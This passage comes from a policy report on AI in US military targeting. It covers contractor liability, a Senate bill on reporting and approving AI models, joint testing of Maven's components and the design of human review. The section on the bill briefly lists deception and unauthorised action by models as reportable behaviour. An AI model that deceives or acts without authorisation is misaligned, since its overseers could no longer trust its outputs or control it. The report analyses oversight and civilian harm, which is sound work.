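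The US government is largely immune from lawsuits over its forces' combat activities in wartime, so people injured by a strike may try to sue a supplier. American courts have given military contractors two main protections.

The first comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

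1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design involves trade-offs, such as safety against combat performance, that the government should make. If juries could punish contractors for the government's choice, contractors would refuse the work or raise their prices.

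A general-purpose language model fits this defence badly. The maker usually designed it for millions of customers before the Pentagon bought it, and the design consists of billions of numerical values set during training. Nobody in government approved those values as an engineer would approve a drawing of a hatch. The district court found that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and a supplier could present that as approval of the design. But testing how a product behaves does not amount to specifying it, and a requirement to "summarise reports accurately" is hardly precise.

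The second condition is then also hard to meet. If the specification requires accuracy, a summary that wrongly places a missile transporter at a water depot does not conform to it. If the specification allows a certain error rate, the supplier must prove that the model stayed within that rate in the conditions of the strike, which may be impossible without logs that only the military holds.

A supplier can more easily meet the third condition, though a standard notice that models make mistakes probably would not cover a specific fault the supplier had already found. The condition covers only dangers that the supplier knows of, so a supplier that avoids learning how the military uses its model has less to warn about. The contractual duty to disclose faults should therefore include a duty to test for them.

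An integrator might have a stronger claim to the government contractor defense than the model's maker. If the Army had specified exactly how Maven should display a detection, and Palantir had built it that way and disclosed the drawbacks it knew of, the case would be much more like Boyle's.

The second protection covers contractors who work alongside troops. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), Iraqis who said they were abused at Abu Ghraib prison sued the companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators. The D.C. Circuit blocked the claims, holding that state law could not apply to a contractor integrated into combat activities over which the military kept command authority. On that reasoning, an engineer tuning Maven inside an operations centre would have had strong protection, even for careless work that no officer had asked for.

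The Supreme Court narrowed this protection in 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor*. A suicide bomber severely injured Winston Hencely, an American soldier, at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, and an Army investigation blamed Fluor for supervising him poorly. A lower court had blocked Hencely's claim because it arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of.

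A supplier's liability may now depend on what the military told it to do. Firm B can still argue that it followed a military decision if an officer ordered it to remove the links to the original images, but not if it removed them on its own initiative to make the tool faster. Written instructions are therefore valuable to both the firm and the military.

Even so, the family of a worker killed at the depot would find a lawsuit very hard to win. Hencely was an American soldier suing over a contractor's supervision of its own worker. A foreign family would have to persuade an American court to hear the case and prove which company's product caused the error, with most of the evidence classified. The government could also intervene to protect state secrets. The government could more realistically sue for breach of contract, but any money would go to the Treasury.

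Company officers can also face criminal charges for complicity in war crimes. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, and under Article 25 of its statute a person who assists a crime must usually act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Some other courts have required only that the person knew what the help was for. In 1946 a British military court sentenced to death Bruno Tesch, who had supplied poison gas to concentration camps knowing that the SS used it to kill people. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government the raw material for mustard gas.

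Those cases differ greatly from an honest targeting error. Complicity requires a crime by someone else, and neither the captain nor the colonel in the depot case committed a war crime. Executives would be at much greater risk if they learned that a customer was deliberately attacking civilians and they kept supplying and adapting the software that selected those civilians as targets. Their limited visibility protects them here too, at least until someone sends them evidence of the attacks.

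### The Senate bill on AI contracts

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656), which went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill would make some of the contract terms above legal requirements. Every Pentagon contract for a "frontier" model, meaning a powerful general-purpose model that the defense secretary designates, would need a clause on reporting incidents. The Pentagon would have to add the clause to existing contracts within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

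Suppliers would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model, foreign attempts to penetrate it, a compromised supply chain or tampering with its training data or safeguards. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and materially concerning behaviour that they had not already disclosed, such as deception or unauthorised action. The Pentagon would notify Congress within a week and pass each report to recipients including the contracting officer, who can order a repair, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees Maven. The command conducting the strikes is not on the list of recipients, though the secretary could add it.

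S.4656 also covers software that recommends targets for lethal operations, which Directive 3000.09 mostly does not. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve such software in writing, after officials had tested it and documented its limitations and how it can fail. Each approved use would need an identified person or chain of command with the practical ability to pause it. The bill would also ban most autonomous weapons and many uses of AI to track or profile people in the United States, which is close to Anthropic's two restrictions. Having Congress set these limits would address much of the objection to leaving them to a company.

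The reporting clause would help less with ordinary faults. Firm A's detection model is probably not a frontier model, so Firm A would have no duty to report under the bill. Firm B would have that duty, but it may not cover a tendency to confuse two vehicles' locations. Such a tendency is not a security breach, and it is not obviously the kind of behaviour the bill describes unless the Pentagon's guidance says so. The bill also does not require suppliers to announce routine updates, so the change to the time stamp could still reach Maven without notice.

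## Testing the combined system and approving changes to it

Even if Firm A had given notice of its new time stamp, somebody would still have had to run the two firms' models together to discover the errors in the summaries. Testing each product alone would not have found this fault, although it is easier to organise because it involves only one supplier, one contract and one set of example cases.

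### How components that pass their own tests fail together

Two firms may use the same label differently. Suppose Firm A's model labels any truck that could carry a launch tube a "launcher", because an analyst can easily dismiss the mistaken labels. Firm B's language model takes these labels as input, but it learned the word from intelligence reports, where it usually means a confirmed launcher. When Firm A's model labels three trucks at a depot, Firm B's model writes that three missile launchers are parked there, even though both firms have followed their own documentation.

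A detection can also be correct and still contribute to a disputed strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian harm monitor Airwars, describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's computer vision picked out a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if his account is true, a test of the detection model alone would have counted this as a success, because the model correctly detected a vehicle, though it could not identify the people inside.

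Warnings can disappear between components. Firm A's model may note that cloud hid half the vehicle, and Firm B's model may omit that note when told to fit the day's detections on one page. A colonel who reads only the summary would then have no reason to ask about cloud. Officials frequently used Maven's AI tools when compiling one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a source in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report.

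Software that sorts detections from two firms by confidence score may be comparing different quantities. One firm's 90 percent may mean that nine in ten such labels were right in testing, while the other's may mean only that the model scored that label well above the alternatives.

Even a carefully measured score can mislead planners in a new place, where launchers may be rarer than in the test set. Suppose a model finds 90% of launchers and wrongly labels 1% of other trucks as launchers. On a test set of 500 launchers and 500 other trucks, it labels 450 launchers correctly and 5 other trucks wrongly, so about 99% of its "launcher" labels are right. In a city with 10 launchers among 10,000 trucks, the same model produces 9 correct "launcher" labels and about 100 wrong ones, so only about 8% are right.

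The hardest fault to find is an error in data that several components share. If an old database entry lists a clinic as a warehouse, the map, the language model and the check against the no-strike list may all repeat the error, and staff will think they have three confirmations. In its preliminary assessment of the Minab strike, reported by Klare, Central Command found that intelligence maps did not show that part of a former military base had become a school. A joint test could also miss such an error if the testers took their correct answers from the same database. At least some test cases need answers from an independent source, such as recent images or local records.

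### Three components that each fail on 5% of cases

Failures can accumulate even when every component reads the others' output correctly. In this invented example, Firm A's model detects vehicles, Firm B's model writes the summary, and Firm C's software looks up what stands at each location. Each component fails on 5% of cases, the most its specification allows. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases.

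| How the failures fall | Cases in which at least one component fails | Share of all cases | Cases in which all three fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the same cases | 50 | 5% | 50 |
| Independently of one another | About 143 | 14.3% | About 0.1 |
| Never on the same case | 150 | 15% | 0 |

If the three components each work 95% of the time and fail independently, the chance that all three work is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, so at least one fails in 14.3% of cases. That is almost three times the 5% failure rate that each supplier promised, even though every supplier has met its specification. Far fewer cases would end in a wrong nomination, because analysts catch some errors and others involve trucks that nobody wants to strike.

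The pipeline's error rate could exceed 15%, because that figure includes only failures that a supplier's own test would detect. If the misread time stamp caused errors in another 2% of cases, the total could reach 17%, and only a test of the whole system would reveal the additional errors.

The total failure rate is lowest when all three components fail on the same cases, but these failures may be the hardest to catch. An error in a shared database tends to make the three outputs agree on the same wrong answer, so comparing them may not reveal it. If failures are independent, all three components fail together in only about one case in 8,000, and a planner who compared the outputs would usually notice a conflict. Checks between components are therefore useful only if the components don't rely on the same data.

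A buyer can set a limit for each supplier based on the combined failure rate it will accept. If that rate is 5%, each of three independent components may fail on no more than about 1.7% of cases, and each of ten on no more than about 0.5%. A joint test is still needed to confirm the combined rate.

To be 95% confident that the combined system's failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 representative cases in a row without a failure, because a system with a 1% failure rate would get through that many only about one time in twenty. For a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Strictly speaking, they have to restart the count whenever a supplier changes a component.

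### Does the legal review of weapons cover decision-support software?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

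Lawyers disagree about whether this duty applies to software like Maven. Those who think it doesn't argue that American regulations generally define a weapon as something intended to injure people or damage property, and that a map with yellow boxes on it does neither. They add that commanders also plan attacks with radios, binoculars and spreadsheets, and nobody submits those for legal review.

The argument for a review relies on the words "means or method", which the ICRC, in its 2006 guide to weapon reviews, interprets as covering both weapons and how forces use them. Software that proposes hundreds of targets a day changes how a force fights much more than new binoculars do. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar then at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argued on similar grounds in 2022 that reviews should extend to some decision-support systems. This is the better interpretation for a system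 that nominates targets or ranks weapons, though states have not generally accepted it. It would be hard to justify for a tool that files situation reports.

If a review did cover Maven, the lawyers would need evidence from a joint test showing, for example, whether staff could verify a target in the time the system usually left them. They might then approve the language model for summarising reports but forbid staff to take coordinates from it. The ICRC's guide also calls for a new review after a modification that alters how a weapon functions, so replacing the language model could require one.

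Additional Protocol I requires each state that has joined it to conduct its own legal review of new weapons. This creates a practical difficulty for NATO, because all its members except the United States and Turkey have joined. Belgium, for example, might have to review a system that NATO's communications agency bought and Palantir built, and its lawyers could do little without test results from both the agency and the company.

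Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that states should have to prove, before using such tools, that their staff can still verify targets and take precautions. Shoker formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University. Their argument does not rest on Article 36. Their proposal would make testing part of complying with the ordinary rules on attack, whether or not lawyers classify the tools as weapons.

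### Testing with real users

Companies mostly test language models to compare them with competitors' models or to show what their own can do in controlled conditions. Shoker and Dorsey think these tests are a poor guide to military use because the tests leave out stress, rank, time pressure and people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. They want armed forces to test the model together with its data, its screens, its operators, the command structure and the pace of work.

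American law calls much of this operational testing, meaning a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A major weapons programme generally cannot move to full production until it has completed such a test, and the contractor's employees may take part only in the roles they would have in combat. These rules suit tanks better than software, which has no production run and may change every few weeks. It is not publicly clear whether Maven must pass such a test before a new component goes into use.

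A useful test of Maven would have an ordinary targeting cell use the whole system for several days at the pace of a real campaign. The testers would know the truth about every site and would plant a few faults, such as an outdated entry, a missing cloud warning and a changed time stamp. They would count wrong nominations and missed targets, and trace each error to the step where it began. A second cell would work on the same cases without the language model. If both cells got the same share of their nominations wrong but the first made three times as many nominations, it would also make about three times as many wrong ones.

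The Pentagon has published one result that directly concerns civilians. According to Shoker and Dorsey, its annual report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence says that the centre developed an AI assistant and a layer of civilian data for Maven. Together they reportedly cut the time needed to validate such data by 97 percent during an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that saving time is different from improving accuracy. To judge accuracy, a reader would need to know whether staff found as many wrong entries with the faster process as they did before.

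The offices best placed to answer such questions have lost many of their staff. The civilian protection centre shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, and Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten to one. In May 2025 he also cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent overseer of such tests, by roughly half, to 46.

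### Who can demand a joint test and who signs for it

Firm A cannot demand a joint test, because it has no right to use Firm B's model. Palantir can test whatever it has installed in Maven and, as the integrator, is the natural company to do so, but it would be judging its own work. It also cannot require the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to explain a label.

The Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees Maven, has the strongest claim to demand a joint test. But if Firm B's contract does not require the firm to supply a test version and an engineer, the Army may have to negotiate and pay for both. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can insist on adequate testing for programmes under the director's oversight. A commander can also refuse to let staff use an untested tool, but that refusal is hard to sustain in wartime if the tool has replaced one that staff depended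 on.

Software may need several signatures before it runs on a military network, and some have little to do with accuracy. An authorising official signs an authority to operate, which accepts the security risks of connecting the software, such as break-ins and leaks. That signature does not mean that anyone has measured how often the software gives the wrong location for a launcher. A separate decision to field the system should cover accuracy, but it is not public who makes that decision for a new model in Maven.

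Recent policy favours speed. The January 2026 memo that required "any lawful use" wording also required officials to get new models to users within 30 days of public release. It set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, including some on testing. Someone who waives a joint test accepts a risk, just as someone who approves its results does, and should have to sign for it in the same way.

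The officer accountable for the whole system should sign for the joint test, since that officer will answer for faults between components. The signed document should give the exact versions tested, the combined failure rate, the known faults and any untested conditions, such as snow or dense cities. It should lapse when a supplier makes a substantial change. Commanders with engagement authority need a short version in plain language, because they would otherwise rely on a system whose error rate somebody else had accepted.

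The officer also needs the power to withdraw approval. An opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus proposes that Congress create a "civilian stop rule", which would suspend the relevant system in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. In a shared pipeline, it is hard to decide which system is the relevant one. After the strike on the water depot, the Army could suspend Firm B's summaries and keep Firm A's detections only if it knew which had failed. Until then, it would have to suspend both or risk a second error. Suspending all of Maven would also remove the map that shows the no-strike sites.

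### Replacing Claude

After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon began replacing Claude in Maven during the campaign against Iran. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called it simple to swap one model for another. It takes longer to get security approvals for the new model and rebuild the tools and routines that staff had built on the old one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that people may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. For example, if Claude tended to miscount vehicles and its replacement tends to misplace them, a careful analyst could recount every vehicle and still nominate the wrong site as a target.

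The best public account of the replacement tests is The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report from May. Starting in early March, 25 "power users" in five theatre commands used a platform separate from Maven to compare models from companies including OpenAI and Google. A senior official said the models answered the same prompts differently, and that adjusting the prompts for each model helped get the best results from each. The official released no measurements or rankings but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation.

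Those tests could show which model experienced users preferred and perhaps which tasks suited it, but not how it would handle Firm A's labels inside Maven, because it was not running there. Power users are also unlikely to be typical, since they probably write better prompts and notice more odd answers than a captain new to the planning staff. The finding about prompts complicates testing too, because staff who rewrite their prompts for a new model change the model and the prompts at the same time.

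A change of language model should trigger several tests, few of which appear in public accounts of the replacement.

| Test | What it could catch | What is public about the 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security review | Leaks, tampering, unsafe connections | Required on classified networks; results not published |
| Rerunning old cases with known answers | Mistakes that Claude did not make | Not reported |
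| Checking labels, time stamps and warnings at each handover | Misunderstandings between components | Not reported |
| Trials with users | Misplaced trust, unsuitable prompts | 25 power users, on a separate platform; results not published |
| Trials of all of Maven at wartime pace | Errors that staff miss when hurried | Not reported |
| Running both models side by side for a period | Disagreements on live data | Not reported |

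The Pentagon may have done more testing than it has disclosed. The district court found that the Pentagon had tested each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, and the Pentagon presumably did the same for Claude's replacements.

The date of the change is also uncertain. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said that it would take more than a month just to start the transition (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 1 May, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move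 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

The BBC's report of 5 October is hard to reconcile with that. A Pentagon official said the department had now stopped using Anthropic's products, but several people familiar with the matter said it was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They said Claude was embedded in Maven, where staff used it and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Kahn took the delay as a sign that such models are "not just plug and play".

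Both accounts could be partly right. The BBC's sources did not clearly say that the late-September use went through Maven. Some of it may have been at the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department and was still allowed to use Anthropic's products despite the ban, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Palantir might also have moved its standard tools to another model while some commands kept older tools that ran on Claude. Or Michael may have been wrong about Maven. Someone investigating a July strike could not tell from these statements which model had summarised the intelligence, and would need the system's version logs.

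Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. He gave no error rates. Users may prefer a model because it writes clearly and answers quickly, and a confident summary that puts the transporter at the depot would be both clear and quick.

The Pentagon now wants several models available at once because, Michael says, relying on one supplier leaves forces exposed if that supplier falls behind. This is sensible, but it multiplies the testing. Three language models and four detection models make 12 pairs, each with its own possible errors in interpreting labels. Michael expects competitive new models every month or two, so nobody could run a full wartime trial for each. A practical rule would be to rerun a large set of stored cases automatically after every update, and to hold a full trial when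 a new model arrives or staff start using an existing one for a new task.

### What is known about performance

The published accuracy figures for Maven are old. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), citing Katrina Manson's history, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. In February 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow.

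Those numbers are of little use for judging the system in December 2026, because suppliers have since replaced or retrained the models repeatedly. The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones. Even a current figure for tanks would cover only the detection model, and nobody could work out from it how often Maven as a whole leads staff to nominate the wrong site.

Shabibi's Airwars investigation, published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, looks at civilian harm instead of accuracy. Manson had reported that US special forces received Maven's AI at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after.

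| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect an increase in that rate to about 0.52. The share of strikes with reported casualties also rose, but there were only roughly 9 such strikes before and a little over 30 after, so the increase could be due to chance.

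The study can't establish that Maven caused either increase, because it has no comparison group, such as a similar campaign without the software, and other things changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and deaths without AI. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept acknowledges these influences and says AI's role is almost impossible to isolate because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

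The troops also may not have been using the software. According to a Lawfare review of Manson's book, special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. If it stayed off for long, Shabibi's "after" period includes many strikes made without Maven. The comparison would be much stronger if Airwars knew when the operators switched Maven back on and which strikes it had contributed to.

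Shabibi's narrower conclusion is sound. He found no evidence that introducing AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, although supporters of AI targeting have often said that it would. AI may still reduce harm elsewhere. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record. Showing recent images beside an old database entry could have saved the clinic. But a force that uses the time AI saves to strike more targets may kill more civilians in total, even if each strike becomes safer.

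Shoker and Dorsey cite an Airwars count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, but that total alone is not enough to determine what AI contributed. Estimating that would require a list of the strikes in which staff used each component, together with what investigators later found at each site.

The military may not always have such a list. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reports that Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the first civilian killed in a series of strikes that the military had acknowledged carrying out with AI's help. When The Independent and Airwars investigated, Central Command said it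 "did not know".

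## Assigning human review across the components

If Central Command does not know which strikes AI contributed to, it cannot say whether anyone checked the AI's contribution. Testing gives a command a rough idea of how many errors to expect, but catching a particular error during an operation takes human review, in which a person examines a component's output and has the power to reject it. In the water depot case, neither the captain nor the colonel opened the images, so the colonel's review could not catch the captain's mistake.

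No command has enough reviewers to examine every output. Someone has to choose which outputs the reviewers examine, for how long, and alongside what other evidence, and that choice affects which errors lead to a strike.

### Four kinds of check

Public statements about human control usually concern the final decision to strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, as writing in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A target may go through three other checks before that decision, and taking care at the end does not make up for careless work earlier.

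| Check | Question | What the reviewer needs to see | What the reviewer can reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking a label | Does the label match the object in the image? | The original image, its date and any warning about cloud or angle | One label |
| Vetting the intelligence | Is the site what the file describes, and is the evidence recent? | The sources behind the nomination, including some from outside the shared database | The evidence, though under the 2018 doctrine the commander may go ahead anyway |
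| Validating the target | Would a strike serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement? | The file, the no-strike list and the current rules | The target's place on the list |
| Approving the strike | Should this unit attack now, with this weapon? | A current view of the site, the estimate of civilian harm and legal advice | The strike |

Vetting, which is optional, is the only check on whether the transporter was really at the depot. Checking the labels would not have saved the depot, because Firm A's model had labelled the transporter and the tankers correctly. Validation would probably not have saved it either, since a missile transporter is a lawful target and well worth striking. The colonel then had a valid target to approve.

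The word "validation" can obscure what a person checked. CSIS writes that Maven's interface allows "human validation" of AI labels, which in this report's terms is only a label check. A spokesperson who says a person validated every target could mean that an analyst glanced at a yellow box.

### The time available

Accounts of Maven often repeat two figures from the 18th Airborne Corps: a targeting cell of 20 people and a rate of 1,000 decisions an hour. The corps did achieve the small cell. According to Probasco, roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. This was during Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that range from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

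Probasco describes 1,000 decisions an hour as a rate Army leaders hoped to reach, and counts dismissing a target as a decision too. In August 2024 the trade publication C4ISRNET reported that the corps could pass a target in under a minute but still called the higher rate the "ultimate goal". Neither source reports that 20 people ever made 1,000 decisions in an hour.

Meeting the goal would give twenty people one hour to make 1,000 decisions. They would have 72,000 seconds between them, or 72 seconds per decision. If two people checked every decision, each would have 36 seconds to open the file, read it, look at the images, ask a colleague and record the answer.

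Approval allows even less time per request, because a command cannot share engagement authority among all 20. One commander deciding on 1,000 requests in an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. If staff first dismissed 900 of them, the commander would have 36 seconds for each of the remaining 100.

The campaign against Iran was much slower than this. The 1,000 targets of the first day averaged about 42 an hour, which would give a cell of 20 people about 29 minutes of work per target. According to a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed, the pace over the first 96 hours was about half that, so the same cell would have had nearly an hour per target.

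Such averages are a poor guide to what happened. Far more than 20 people worked on the campaign, they also had to consider targets that nobody struck, and staff had built many of the files months earlier. The pace alone does not explain a check that lasted only seconds. If reviewers in Iran had so little time, it was probably because of how the command assigned the work.

AI also gives reviewers more to read. In a 2025 experiment described in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, software from each of two vendors produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to read one vendor's output. Some of the answers in these tests were also plausible but wrong, as the title of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* indicates.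 In practice an officer would look at the top few options for each problem, so the ranking would need review as much as the options do.

### Three arrangements

A command can put all its review effort into the final approval, place a reviewer wherever one component passes its output to another, or vary the depth of each check with the risk. The times below assume 20 people and 1,000 decisions an hour.

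| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can reject | Time per check | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One final approval | The finished request, with a location, a summary, a proposed weapon and the expected harm | The strike | 72 seconds if all 20 could approve, 3.6 if only one commander can | Earlier errors that left no trace in the request |
| A check at each handover | What went into one component and what came out | That output, before the next component uses it | 36 seconds with two checks, 18 with four | Errors in data that all the reviewers share, and objects that no model detected |
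| Depth that depends on risk | A summary for routine cases and the underlying sources for risky ones | The label, the evidence or the whole nomination | For example, 9 minutes for 100 cases and 20 seconds for the other 900 | Risky cases that look routine |

With a single approval, everyone knows whose decision it was. It also suits a commander whose staff have already vetted the request and have time to answer questions. But the commander can't tell from the request alone whether the summary behind it is wrong. To find the error in the depot request, the colonel would have had to repeat the captain's work, and a commander with dozens of requests waiting will rarely do that.

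Reviewers at the handovers are better placed to catch faults between components. Someone comparing Firm A's detections with Firm B's summary would see two locations, four kilometres apart, for the same transporter, even without knowing anything about the enemy's missiles.

Checking every handover causes delay and leads to the rejection of some good targets. If four reviewers in sequence each wrongly reject 5% of the correct nominations they receive, together they reject about 19%. Commanders may accept that loss for buildings but not for launchers about to fire. Having several reviewers can also make each one feel less responsible, since the analyst may assume that the planner will look at the images, and the planner may assume that the analyst already has.

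Reviewing risky cases for longer makes better use of the same staff. Spending nine minutes on each of 100 risky cases uses 54,000 of the 72,000 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds for each of the other 900. The quality of review then depends mostly on how well the cases are sorted. If the sorting rule uses a database that lists a clinic as a warehouse, the clinic gets only 20 seconds of review.

A safer rule would rely on facts that a false entry cannot easily hide. It could require a full check of any building, any entry that nobody has updated in a year, and any target that can wait. Staff could also give a random 5% of routine cases the full nine-minute check to find out how often the sorting goes wrong. These 45 extra checks would take about seven hours of work, so the command would have to accept fewer decisions an hour or add staff.

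The number of cases that need human review also depends on the software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second gave better warning of which answers were doubtful. At 1,000 decisions an hour, the first system would need 96 more reviews each hour, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss a large staffing cost.

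People already vary how carefully they check without being told to. Users of AI agents interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked more when they thought the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry, and some did not notice at the time that they had stopped checking. With a written rule, the command at least has to decide which targets get less attention, and an investigator can see who decided. Risk-based review is probably the best arrangement for a system like Maven, provided that the officer accountable for the whole system signs the rule for sorting targets by risk.

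### When two reviewers miss the same error

A second reviewer helps only if they can see something the first could not, or might notice something the first overlooked. In a hypothetical example, a pipeline produces 50 wrong nominations. In 30 of them, a careful person could see the mistake, such as a tanker labelled as a transporter, so a second reviewer might catch what the first missed. The other 20 rest on false database entries, such as one that lists a district of small bakeries as rocket workshops. A second reviewer is unlikely to catch these, because both reviewers consult the same entries, which support the nominations.

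Suppose each reviewer independently catches 80% of the visible errors. The first reviewer misses 6 of the 30, and the second misses about 1 of those 6. Neither catches any of the 20 errors that aren't visible, so about 21 wrong targets remain after both reviews.

| What the reviewers can see | Wrong targets after one check | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 errors visible, 20 hidden by the shared entry | 26 | About 21 | About 20 |
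| All 50 errors visible | 10 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| As in the top row, but the second reviewer also has recent images that expose 80% of the false entries | 26 | About 5 | – |

Adding a third reviewer who uses the same database saves roughly one more target, while giving the second reviewer fresh images saves about 16 and requires no extra staff. A command that finds too many errors getting through should therefore examine its reviewers' sources before recruiting more reviewers.

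The 80% figures also depend on the second reviewer checking as carefully as the first. A reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may look less closely. If the second reviewer catches only 40% of the remaining visible errors, nearly 4 will get through instead of 1. Hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded an answer would reduce this effect, and the only drawback is that the two will occasionally disagree.

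### Experiments on machine advice

Reviewers may rely on a machine more than its record justifies (automation bias) or ignore it despite a good record (algorithm aversion). US forces have suffered from both. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the automatic functions of Patriot air defence systems contributed to three deaths, and crews had habitually left the automatic settings on. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the opposite failure, in which the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. It reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

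Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in about 20% of cases. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These rates include changes to the right answer, so they show how easily people could be persuaded more than how often they were misled.

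The survey took place in 2022 and tested the general public. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to answer correctly. Across all of those rounds, including the ones in which the AI's advice was right, cadets switched to wrong advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

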